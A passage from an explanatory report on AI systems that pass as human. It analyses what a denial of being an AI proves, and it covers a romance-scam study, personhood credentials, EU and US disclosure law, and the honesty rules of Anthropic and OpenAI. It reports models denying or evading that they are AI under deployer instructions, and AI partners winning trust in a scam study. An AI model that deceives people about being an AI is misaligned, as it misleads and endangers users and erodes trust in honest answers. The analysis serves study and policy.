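They argue that developers should instead build disclosure into the model itself, for example by training it to resist contrary instructions or by adding a filter that detects the question and blocks a false answer. Developers already use similar methods against other kinds of misuse. A deceiver could still retrain an open-weight model, but that takes more skill than writing a one-sentence instruction, so these safeguards would stop some people.

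Gausen and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler idea, a standard phrase that would make any AI disclose that it is an AI. With a fixed phrase, disclosure would no longer depend on how someone worded the question, but this would help only people who knew the phrase, and deceivers would know exactly which response to train out of their systems.

They also point out that no such measure directly helps someone who never thinks to ask. Such a measure might still discourage a deceiver, who has to either risk being asked or suppress the answer, though suppressing it takes only about five words with current models.

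### What a denial proves

Suppose that people never say they are AI, and that AI systems disclose at rate d when someone asks. An answer without a disclosure then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − d, and the chance that the counterpart is an AI becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The next table applies this formula to four disclosure rates. The highest is close to the best model's rate when playing a role, the middle two are the averages for customer service and dating, and the lowest is typical of a model told not to disclose that it is an AI.

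| Disclosure rate d | Starting from p = 10% | Starting from p = 50% | Starting from p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 29% |
| 40% | 6% | 38% | 71% |
| 17% | 8% | 45% | 77% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% | 79% |

If AI systems disclose what they are 90% of the time when asked, a denial is far stronger evidence that the counterpart is human than anything people pick up from ordinary conversation. If they disclose only 5% of the time, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, about the same as a verdict of "human" from the judges who did poorly in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Asking can therefore reassure people only where AI systems still disclose what they are under the deployer's instructions.

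Even a fairly reliable denial may not be enough when the stakes are high. If mistaking an AI for a person is ten times as bad as mistaking a person for an AI, it makes sense to treat a counterpart as an AI when the chance that it is one is above about 9%. Someone who starts at 50% and gets a denial at d = 90% ends up almost exactly at that threshold.

Asking whether a counterpart is an AI is still worthwhile, because the question takes a few seconds and a "yes" is nearly conclusive. People occasionally call themselves bots as a joke, but a serious "yes" from a real person must be rare.

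#### Evasive answers

The formula treats all answers without a disclosure alike, although an evasive answer may raise the probability that the counterpart is an AI, while a denial lowers it. In *RealityTest*, models evaded the question in 20% of responses and claimed to be human in 35%. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of real people evade it and the other 95% say they are human. An evasive answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which raises a 50% presumption of AI to 80%. A claim to be human has a ratio of about 0.37, which lowers the same presumption to 27%.

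How often real people evade the question of whether they are an AI probably depends on the setting. A support agent who hears it every week may have a ready answer, while someone on a dating site may be offended and change the subject. It would therefore be unfair to treat evasion as proof that someone is an AI.

#### Which AI systems remain after a denial

AI systems differ in how they answer when asked whether they are AI, so a denial rules out some kinds but not others. Suppose half of all counterparts are people, a quarter are AI systems whose deployers allow disclosure (d = 90%), and a quarter are AI systems instructed not to disclose (d = 5%).

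| Counterpart | Before asking | After an answer without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 66% |
| AI free to disclose | 25% | 3% |
| AI told to conceal | 25% | 31% |

The denial lowers the chance that the user is talking to an AI from 50% to 34%, but raises the chance of a concealed AI from 25% to 31%, because it mostly rules out the systems that posed little danger. Better disclosure by honest companies would not fix this, because it would remove more of the harmless systems without affecting the concealed ones. A denial may therefore be reassuring on a company's support line but nearly worthless from a stranger who has started talking about investments.

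### Trust in an AI that poses as a person

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, tested how far people would trust a concealed AI. For a week, 22 participants messaged two partners they believed were people, although one was an AI.

Participants trusted the AI partner significantly more than the human one (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human.

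The study was small, so the gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps and gave different reasons, which may explain part of the gap. Most participants came from a university, the human partners were not professional swindlers, and the stakes were much lower than in a real scam. The experiment is stronger evidence that an AI can win a stranger's trust over several days than that it does so better than an experienced criminal.

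Suspicion did little to protect the participants. Some briefly wondered whether the AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided that it was. One asked whether the partner was using AI to reply and accepted an excuse about working between messages. In a separate check, the researchers gave three commercial models similar instructions and asked each of them five direct questions, 20 times per question. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers. At that rate, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it gives no evidence either way.

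Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. But the task was also easier by then, because participants knew that exactly one partner was an AI and could compare the two after a week of messages. The result fits Levine's truth-default theory well, since the clues were there but few people had been looking for them.

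### How a deceiver might adapt

If most people came to presume that strangers were AI, fewer would believe a deceiver who used AI to play an invented person. The deceiver could then impersonate a real person with an old account, real friends or a verified profile.

A simple model shows when this would pay. Let G be the average gain from each target who believes the deceiver. An invented person costs almost nothing, and a share 1 − p of targets believe in one. A borrowed identity costs c per target, and a share b believe in it whatever they presume about strangers. Borrowing is more profitable when

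bG − c > (1 − p)G

or, rearranged,

p > 1 − b + c / G

Suppose that G is £5, b is 80%, and a borrowed identity costs £80 and works for 100 targets, so that c is £0.80. (These values are invented.)

| Presumption p | Profit per target, invented person | Profit per target, borrowed identity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £4.50 | £3.20 |
| 36% | £3.20 | £3.20 |
| 50% | £2.50 | £3.20 |
| 90% | £0.50 | £3.20 |

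As suspicion rises from 10% to 90%, the value of the deceiver's best option falls from £4.50 to £3.20, a loss of 29%. An honest stranger with no record to show has no alternative, so the share of people who believe the stranger is human falls from 90% to 10%. General suspicion therefore hurts honest newcomers far more than it hurts a deceiver who can buy a way around it.

Making identities harder to borrow would change this. If an identity cost £300, profit per target would fall to £1, and borrowing would be the better choice only when p was above 80%. Closing stolen accounts quickly would have a similar effect, because each identity could be used on fewer targets.

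The model probably overstates how well borrowed identities work. If stolen accounts became common, people would learn to doubt them too, and b would fall. People would then also start to trust honest people with genuine records less. The model also leaves out the people whose identities deceivers borrow, who may have to persuade their own friends that they are not swindlers.

Deceivers could also adapt without stealing an identity. One could pose as the AI assistant of the target's bank. Someone with an AI default would expect an AI and might not ask whose it was. Another could have a real person answer a video call or pass some other check, and leave the rest of the conversation to software. Swindlers who don't use AI would gain too, because they can prove that they are human, and relieved targets might take this as a sign of honesty.

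### Evidence that deceivers borrow identities

Some evidence shows that deceivers already use borrowed identities. In interviews with Gressel and colleagues about scam operations, people described setting up profiles with purchased identities, which typically cost $70 to $100. Gausen and colleagues mention kidnapping scams in which criminals clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. The relative is real, so the family's presumption about strangers does not apply.

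None of this shows that suspicion caused deceivers to borrow real people's identities. Purchased identities also help swindlers get past platforms' checks, and a cloned relative is more persuasive than a stranger even to someone who has never heard of AI. The idea that deceivers will switch to real identities as suspicion grows is an inference from their incentives. Fraud reports could test it by showing whether the share involving a real person's identity rises fastest where people are most suspicious of strangers.

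Suspicion may also reduce fraud less than the model implies, because some people are less suspicious than others. If most people ignore a message but sending one costs almost nothing, a deceiver can send more and concentrate on whoever replies. Those who reply will tend to be the least suspicious, so widespread suspicion would not protect them.

### Whether warnings protect people

The evidence on whether a warning could make people better at recognising AI is discouraging. Even interrogators in the three-party Turing test, who knew that one of their two witnesses was an AI, usually mistook GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human. The 20 correct answers in the romance experiment are more encouraging, but they followed a week of messages. A bank that warns its customers also can't tell them that exactly one of two particular acquaintances is an AI.

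A warning could also make people more suspicious without making them better judges, and even the added suspicion might not protect them much. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, most participants still trusted the other player with money when they knew ChatGPT was choosing. The sums were small and the game gave no sign of fraud, and someone who discovered that a romantic partner was an AI would surely react more strongly.

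Advice such as never sending money to someone you have not met doesn't require people to recognize an AI, and it also covers human swindlers. Gressel and colleagues warned nobody in advance, so their experiment can't show whether such advice works, or whether a warning that a partner might be an AI does. A follow-up could give some participants the advice and others the warning, then count how many in each group complied with the AI's request. It should also count how many refused the same request from a real person. Otherwise, a warning that made people refuse everyone would look as effective as one that made them refuse only AIs.

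## Proof of personhood, labels and disclosure law

People can rarely find out whether a stranger is human by talking to them or asking directly, so governments and companies are looking for proof that does not depend on the conversation. They can certify that people are human, label AI systems as AI, or identify someone who is responsible for an account.

| Mark | Who issues it | What it proves | How it can fail |
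|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a person" | A government, company or other body that people trust | A real person enrolled, ideally only once | People sell or lend it, or the issuer refuses someone or invents people |
| "This is an AI" | The company that provides or runs the system | The counterpart is an AI | The operator leaves it off, or a swindler copies a bank's label |
| "This person or firm is responsible" | The operator, ideally backed by an official register | Someone can be held to account | The operator stays anonymous or borrows a name |

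Few people gain by falsely claiming to be an AI, so an AI label is usually true. The main problem is that deceivers leave it off. Even a true label may not be enough. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a programmer in a blog post, openly said it was an AI, but nobody knew who ran it.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) bases the idea on two limits of AI systems: they cannot pass for a person in the physical world, and they cannot break modern cryptography. The credential works in four steps.

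1. The applicant enrols with an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer asks for evidence with a physical component, such as a visit in person or a passport, which people can normally get only by showing up somewhere.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant does not already hold one of its credentials and puts a new one on the applicant's phone. It keeps as little information about the applicant as possible.
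3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic message that shows a statement to be true without revealing anything else. The website learns that the visitor holds a valid credential, but not which one.
4. From time to time, the holder has to renew the credential or confirm that they still control it. This limits the use of stolen and sold credentials.

The website also needs to recognise a credential it has seen before, or one person could open a thousand accounts. A common solution is to give each holder a different pseudonym on each site. The phone stores a secret number s and computes

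N = H(s, name of the website)

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof also shows that the phone computed N correctly from the secret in a valid credential. The same person always gets the same N on one forum, so the forum can limit them to one account and keep them out after a ban. On another site they get a different N, and nobody without s can connect the two. If the issuer never learns s, it can't trace the holder either, even by comparing records with the websites.

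Adler and colleagues would let several issuers operate, each giving a person at most one credential. A single issuer would have too much power, while unlimited credentials would let one person pose as many. If a site accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, a deceiver working alone can open three accounts. Opening 1,000 would take the credentials of at least 334 people.

A credential can also show that a real person is behind an AI agent. Adler and colleagues describe agents that admit to being AI but pretend to act for a user who doesn't exist. On an auction site, for example, one buyer could send several agents with very low offers to convince a seller that an item is worth little. If each agent had to show a credential, the site could see that they all belonged to the same person without learning who it was. But the credential wouldn't give the person's name, which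 someone would need in order to sue them.

### A real person may not have written the message

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but it doesn't show who or what is typing. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer could verify a dating profile and then hand it to an AI agent. They also expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets people use a credential without limit. People on these farms would verify accounts and pass them to bots, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs.

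A few such accounts can produce a large share of the messages. Suppose software runs 30 of a site's 1,000 verified accounts, and each of those accounts sends 20 messages for every one that a person sends. Then 3% of the accounts send 600 of every 1,570 messages, or 38%.

Sites could ask for a new check before each message, but a person could pass it and then paste in text from a chatbot. Sites could also look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that is active at all hours, as Adler and colleagues suggest. Looking for such behaviour would bring back some of the guesswork that credentials are supposed to replace.

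Someone who lets an AI agent use their verified account may not mean to deceive anyone. In DiResta's group chat example, the member who let an agent reply from his account was a real person and could have held a genuine credential throughout. A credential also doesn't verify honesty, so a human romance scammer would pass the check.

### Checks in use by late 2026

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a football-sized device called the Orb that scans people's irises. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports World's announcement in October that the video-call service Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck Funds were adopting its technology. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. On Zoom, people who have passed World's checks get a small blue badge. They confirm who they are with a phone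 camera and an app that compares the result with an encrypted record of their iris scan. Companies can choose to require this only for sensitive calls.

According to Nusca, the badge means both that someone is human and that they are who they claim to be. A personhood credential proves only that someone is human. A bank worried about a faked video of its finance director also needs proof of identity, but an anonymous forum would want to avoid collecting that information. World is also promoting its technology for other uses. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes tools, released in September, for adding zero-knowledge proofs to phone apps, including for age checks.

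Large platforms check users, but not always for personhood. In May 2025, soon after the experiment on r/changemyview became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would need to know whether users were human, though not their names. By February 2026, platforms including Reddit and Discord were using a company called Persona to check ages, which could involve a facial scan, according to the Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system*. An age check may not stop one adult from verifying fifty accounts, so it is weak protection against someone who runs many bots.

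Dating apps have adopted face scans specifically to keep out bots (The Tech Buzz, *Dating Apps Turn to Face Scans to Fight Bots*). In June 2025, Tinder began requiring new users in California to take a short video selfie, which it compares with their profile photos and uses to look for the same face on other accounts. This makes it harder to run many profiles but does not show who writes the messages.

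In November 2026 the fitness-tracker company Whoop launched Humans, a social network on which every account has a "verified heartbeat", according to Slashdot's *Whoop Launches a Social Network Where Every User Has a 'Verified Heartbeat'* (2026). A pulse is good evidence that someone is wearing the device, but the wearer can still post text written by a chatbot.

### What a mark does to everyone without one

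Most strangers online still carry no mark of any kind. But once some people or AI systems have one, its absence becomes evidence too. Suppose that a share t of AI systems disclose that they are AI and a share h of people carry a mark that no AI system can get. The chance that an unmarked counterpart is an AI is then

p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − h))

The table uses an invented setting in which 20% of all counterparts are AI systems.

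| AI systems that disclose | People with a human mark | Chance that an unmarked counterpart is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 5% |
| 0% | 10% | 22% |
| 0% | 80% | 56% |
| 0% | 99% | 96% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |

AI labels make unlabelled counterparts look more human, and human marks make unverified people look like bots. These effects cancel out when the same proportion of AI systems and people carry marks, leaving an unmarked stranger as likely to be an AI as before.

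Experiments on fake news have found an effect similar to the first. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed Americans true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, and another saw a "false" label on some of the false headlines. A third group saw "false" labels on some of the false headlines and "true" labels on some of the true ones.

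| Labels shown | Would share false headlines labelled "false" | Would share false headlines without a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "False" only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" and "true" | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The "false" labels worked on the headlines that carried them but made the other false headlines more appealing, probably because some readers assumed fact-checkers had cleared those. Adding "true" labels removed this side effect, because readers no longer had reason to think an unlabeled headline had passed a check.

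People may differ in how they react to AI labels, because a label identifies a counterpart as an AI but doesn't show whether it is honest. The label experiments described earlier can't test this, because each participant saw labels on either all of the AI systems they dealt with or none. A better test would label half the AI accounts in a group chat and then ask participants about the unlabeled accounts.

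The effect of human marks on unverified people has had more attention in theory. Adler and colleagues cite an economic result called unravelling: people who can prove good news will do so, and others then assume that those who stay silent have something to hide. Adler and colleagues apply this to AI agents, and expect people to distrust agents not backed by a verified person.

Unravelling is unfair to people who have good news but can't prove it. A refugee without a passport may be unable to get a credential, and a whistleblower may be afraid to use one. In the fourth row of the table, an unverified counterpart is more likely to be an AI than a person, but 44% of unverified counterparts would still be people. Adler and colleagues warn that readers might dismiss what these people write as disinformation, even when it is true.

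### The law in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this requirement means in practice, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

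The duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, social media bots and AI agents, including those offered in the EU by providers based elsewhere. The system must tell people clearly that it is an AI, no later than the first interaction. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is the word "assistant" or a watermark that only software can read. The system must also disclose this whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

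Under these rules, Cursor's support bot could not have signed its emails "Sam" without disclosing that it was an AI. But if a human employee had drafted the reply with AI, reviewed it properly and sent it, Article 50 would not have required the company to tell the customer that AI was used. Under the guidelines, a customer dealing with a human may therefore still not know whether a person or an AI wrote the words.

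In its guidelines, the European Commission combines two of the three kinds of mark for AI agents. An agent should disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, for example when it makes a booking or negotiates a contract. The Commission suggests that people could verify this through the EU's digital identity wallets, which store official electronic proofs.

The law has two exceptions. The first covers systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but not systems that the public uses to report crimes. The second covers cases where the counterpart is obviously an AI. According to the European Commission, this exception applies only where an average person would have "almost no doubt left", and knowing that chatbots exist does not mean recognising one. The Commission therefore rejects the argument that the exception grows as more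 people presume that every support agent is a bot. In terms of the default presumption, p would have to be close to 1 for the audience the system is likely to meet, not just for experts.

The duty to disclose falls on whoever provides the finished system. A company that builds a support bot on another developer's model and runs it under its own name is responsible for what the bot tells customers, so the company could break the law by instructing the bot to hide that it is an AI. The European Commission only encourages the developer of the underlying model to build in disclosure, so a scammer who ignores the law can still use a model that follows such instructions.

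*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months and gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

Companies that break Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the rules, and anyone can complain to them. According to Brinsa, the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed enforcement priorities and the new duties on 17 September, so enforcement is still at an early stage.

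### The law in the United States

California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, is much narrower. It forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if they mean to deceive that person in order to sell something or influence a vote. It doesn't cover bots used to seek friendship or attention. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A bill to widen the act, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the governor signed a separate law on customer-service chatbots in September 2026.

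Maine requires businesses to disclose a bot whenever it might mislead consumers into thinking it is human (DLA Piper, 2026), regardless of what the operator intended. Many people never ask whether they are dealing with a bot, so it matters that Utah's rule for higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations doesn't depend on their asking. According to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, Utah requires a prominent disclosure in all such dealings, including those involving health or financial services.

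Many of the newest laws concern AI companions. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares how often companions must remind users that they are AI.

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
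| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |

Some of these laws are not yet in force. Washington's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and excludes systems used only for customer service, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). Tennessee has instead banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). *2026 State Chatbot Laws* also describes a trend towards letting individuals sue chatbot operators, whereas earlier AI laws relied mainly on state attorneys general for enforcement.

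Reminders may help users of companion chatbots who forget they are talking to an AI, but most everyday doubts about whether one is talking to an AI arise in customer service, which companion chatbot laws mostly don't cover.

### Objections and replies

Personhood credentials could exclude people who already have the least access to services. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They argue that credentials need not depend on government documents, and that people without credentials also suffer if everyone learns to distrust strangers. Sites can reduce the harm by keeping credentials optional, but this helps less as credentials spread, because people without one look more and more like bots.

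Critics also fear surveillance. The Open Rights Group objects that people in Britain may have to submit facial scans to use ordinary internet services, and that the company checking them has financial ties to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis firm Palantir. A well-designed credential would reveal much less than a face scan or a passport photo. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that users don't have to give the company their photo and that outsiders can inspect its code. But Adler and colleagues concede that a dishonest website could trick people into uploading identity documents by pretending their credential needs renewal. People might also say less online because they don't believe the system is anonymous.

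Whoever issues credentials gains power over who can take part. A government could refuse them to dissidents, and an issuer could create fake people for its own purposes. Bans would also become harsher, because someone banned by mistake could no longer return with a new account. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. With more issuers, someone refused by one can try another, but each deceiver can also collect more credentials, so a site has to decide how many to accept.

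Finally, deceivers can ignore disclosure laws and buy credentials. A romance scammer outside Europe has little to fear from a European regulator. The laws are more likely to change the behaviour of companies with customers, assets and a reputation to lose, which run the support lines where people are most often unsure whether they are talking to an AI. Credentials also hinder criminals somewhat, because a scammer with one verified dating profile can approach fewer victims than one with hundreds, and needs another person's credential after each ban. How much this reduces fraud depends on the price of a borrowed credential. If people rent out their credentials as cheaply as they solve CAPTCHAs for bots, limiting each person to one will do little to reduce fraud.

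## How an honest AI agent should act under suspicion

Disclosure laws require many AI agents to identify themselves as AI, but they leave much of an honest agent's behavior unspecified. The agent may have to deal with a customer who hints that it might be an AI but does not ask, a forum where its work is unwelcome, or a counterpart whose identity it cannot check. People also often trust an agent less once they know it is an AI, so honesty can put it at a disadvantage.

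### Three rules for disclosure

An agent could disclose that it is an AI at the start of every interaction (an upfront rule) or whenever someone sincerely wants to know (an on-request rule). Or it could disclose only where being an AI would matter to the other party (a relevance rule), as it would to a patient who wants advice from someone who has performed surgery.

The upfront rule requires nothing from the other person, while the on-request rule protects only people who think to ask. The relevance rule requires guessing what the other person cares about, and a deployer who would lose business by disclosing has a reason to guess wrong.

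Gausen and colleagues argue for the on-request rule as a minimum that every AI system could meet. They compare it with two other ways to disclose that a system is an AI. A company can put a label in the chat window, but scammers can leave it out, users learn to ignore it, and a phone call has no screen to show it on. Developers can also add a hidden watermark to their models' output, but people have to know that a tool for detecting it exists, and checking speech during a live call is still difficult.

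If the model itself answers whether it is an AI, people don't need a screen or a tool to find out. That answer could also be available in every product that uses the model if developers made it hard to suppress, but they have not yet done so.

Gausen and colleagues prefer answers on request to regular reminders because reminders spoil role-play and other immersive uses. That is a good reason not to interrupt a story every few minutes, but it is a weak argument against a single sentence of disclosure at the start of a support call, which is not an immersive use.

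### Identity and role

This version of the on-request rule distinguishes the fact that a system is an AI from the roles it can perform. If a student asks an AI whether it is a maths tutor, it can truthfully say yes because it is tutoring, but it can't truthfully say that it is human. Gausen and colleagues apply the distinction to several kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Must the AI disclose? |
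|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Are you human?" | Yes |
| About a role | "Are you my girlfriend?" | No |
| Implying a human life | "What was your childhood like?" | No, but it may |
| Stepping out of a story | "You're still an AI, right?" | Yes, by leaving the role |
| Pressing the AI to claim to be human | "Say you are human. Are you an AI?" | Yes |

The rule in the third row leaves a large gap. *RealityTest* found that many people ask about a counterpart's life or background instead of asking directly whether it is an AI. An AI on a dating site could therefore follow the rule and still invent a childhood for someone who was trying to find out whether it was human.

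A stricter rule would forbid an AI from inventing a human past for itself when talking to anyone who has not agreed to fiction. If asked about its childhood, the AI could decline to answer or explain that it never had one, but it could not make one up.

Professional roles are also harder to classify than tutoring, because a patient who asks "Are you a doctor?" usually wants to know about training and a licence, which an AI cannot acquire by playing the role. The "neurosurgeon" in Diep's experiment, who described 25 years of operations, made false factual claims even though nobody had asked whether it was an AI.

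### Four situations

| Situation | Upfront rule | On-request rule | Relevance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support call | Informs every caller | Misses callers who never wonder | Agent has to guess what the caller cares about |
| Forum post | Works if the label stays with the post | Fails readers who cannot ask | Covers a story of illness, but perhaps not a code fix |
| Negotiation for a client | Informs the other side before any offers | Leaves the other side to raise it | Nearly always requires disclosure |
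| Agreed role-play | The user already knows | Lets the user step out of the story | Adds little until the user has doubts |

Someone who calls a support line to ask about opening hours may not care whether a person answers, but someone who is about to explain that an account holder has died may care very much. The agent learns which kind of caller it has only after the conversation has begun, so the relevance rule gives it little reason to delay disclosure. The upfront rule requires one extra sentence and may lose some customers, but under it, the Cursor users who never thought to ask about "Sam" would have learned that it was an AI.

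Readers arrive at a forum post at different times, so there is no clear start at which an agent can disclose that it is an AI. Someone who finds the post through a search engine two years later can't expect an answer to a question and may never see an honest reply further down the page. The disclosure therefore has to stay attached to the account, and preferably to each post.

Readers use forums partly to learn how many people hold an opinion, so even a bland comment misleads them if they count its author as a person. This weakens the case for the relevance rule on forums, although a reader can test a code fix without knowing who wrote it. An honest agent also does not post on a forum that forbids AI comments, such as r/changemyview, even if it would disclose that it is an AI.

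In a negotiation, an honest agent can keep secrets. Suppose it is buying a van for a client who would pay up to £9,000. It need not reveal that limit, but it should not invent a rival seller or a spouse who objects to the price. The seller has good reason to want to know that the buyer's representative is an AI, because software can haggle for days without tiring and make offers to fifty other sellers at once. The agent should disclose that it is an AI and that it is acting for someone else. If the client wants to stay anonymous, the agent can say so, and the seller can ask for a deposit or walk away.

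The seller in this example gives the agent no instructions, so a rule that required honest answers only to "users" could leave the seller out. If the seller's own AI agent asks the question, it should get the same answer, because a person will probably rely on that answer.

In agreed role-play, the user has already chosen to talk to an AI, so the setting serves as upfront disclosure. But a line in the story can be hard to tell from a real question. A user playing a detective may ask a suspect played by the AI "Are you human?" as part of the plot. Gausen and colleagues would have the model disclose whenever it is asked directly, while a rule that requires disclosure only when the question is sincere would let the suspect stay in character.

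A user's sincerity can be hard to judge from text, and an AI that is unsure should step out of the story. If this turns out to be unnecessary, it spoils the scene for a moment and the AI can offer to continue, whereas staying in character may confuse an already confused user further.

No single rule handles all four situations well, but an agent can handle most of them by disclosing upfront that it is an AI wherever people might not know, and by answering sincere questions in every situation. How much more it should say, for instance about the client behind a negotiation, depends partly on what is relevant.

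### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a published description of the character and behaviour it wants them to have. The document relies mainly on Claude's judgment rather than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself".

Anthropic chose a firm rule on identity. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the instruction that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". This applies "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona". A deployer can therefore give Claude another name and personality, but cannot have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. One reader objected to the wording, so Anthropic may have revised it since.

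The same sentence forbids Claude to deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person. This goes further than the rule for when someone asks, because an agent can create that impression without being asked, for example by inventing a childhood on a dating site.

Actual behaviour has fallen short of the rule. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely disclosed that it was an AI when its instructions told it to conceal this. Some of its other answers may have been evasive, but evasion hardly helps a user who sincerely wants to know. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. It also says that it wrote the constitution for general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

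### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

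How far a deployer can override honesty depends on the Spec's ranking of instructions. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can change.
3. Instructions from developers who build products on the models.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which give way even to hints from the context.

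Models should obey a developer unless a root or system rule forbids it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the October update left this ranking essentially unchanged.

Whether an AI support agent stays truthful about its identity therefore depends on the level of the rule that requires it. A root rule against denying being an AI would override a developer's instruction to conceal it, while a user-level or guideline-level default would not. Anthropic's clause says Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, whatever persona it has.

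Other root rules in the Spec offer some protection. They cover breaking the law, with more emphasis in the October version. A developer's instruction to hide that the model is an AI could conflict with these rules where the law requires disclosure, but a model often lacks information about which country the other person is in. OpenAI also prohibits using its models for manipulation in any product, which would cover a romance scam but not obviously a support agent with a human name.

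Competition is a poor safeguard against companies hiding that their assistant is an AI. OpenAI defends giving developers wide latitude by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out to competitors. That may be true when an assistant refuses to discuss anything except shoes, because customers notice and can go elsewhere. But customers who never learn that they talked to an AI have no reason to leave, and a company that discloses may lose business to one that does not.

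The updated Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also warns about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI does not apply this warning to disclosure, but it counts against the relevance rule. An agent that stays silent because it has decided that a customer would not mind talking to an AI does something similar, when it could let the customer decide.

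Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as one of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's as one of character and virtue. A precise rule about identity is useful because outsiders can test it by asking a model the same question a thousand times. Judgment is more useful in situations that no rule covers, such as a nervous hint on a dating site. Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

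### Does honesty matter if everyone assumes an AI?

If everyone presumed that an unknown counterpart was an AI, an AI's false denial that it was one might seem harmless, because nobody would believe it. A human name on a support email would become a convention, like the "Dear" at the start of a letter to a stranger.

In practice, some people would still believe the denial. If an agent talks to a million people and 95% of them presume it is an AI, the other 50,000 do not, and they may include many of the people who know least about AI. A deployer who instructs an agent to deny being an AI evidently expects somebody to believe the denial, since the instruction would otherwise achieve nothing.

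A false denial also makes other counterparts' answers less trustworthy. Because the same model may run thousands of agents, its habit of denying is more like a policy than a single lie. Suppose that half of all counterparts are AI systems and that these disclose 95% of the time when asked. A counterpart who does not disclose then has a 5% chance of being an AI. Now suppose that one developer, whose model runs a tenth of these systems, switches it from always disclosing to always denying. The overall disclosure rate falls to 85%, and the chance that a counterpart who does not disclose is an AI rises to 13%.

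When an AI model falsely claims to be human, real people who say they are human become less credible, even if they have never used that model. People will still believe an honest agent that says it is an AI, but anyone who has learned that AI systems lie about this has reason to doubt what the agent says about refunds and prices. Gausen and colleagues also point to the strain on people, who might have to stay suspicious in every call and text exchange.

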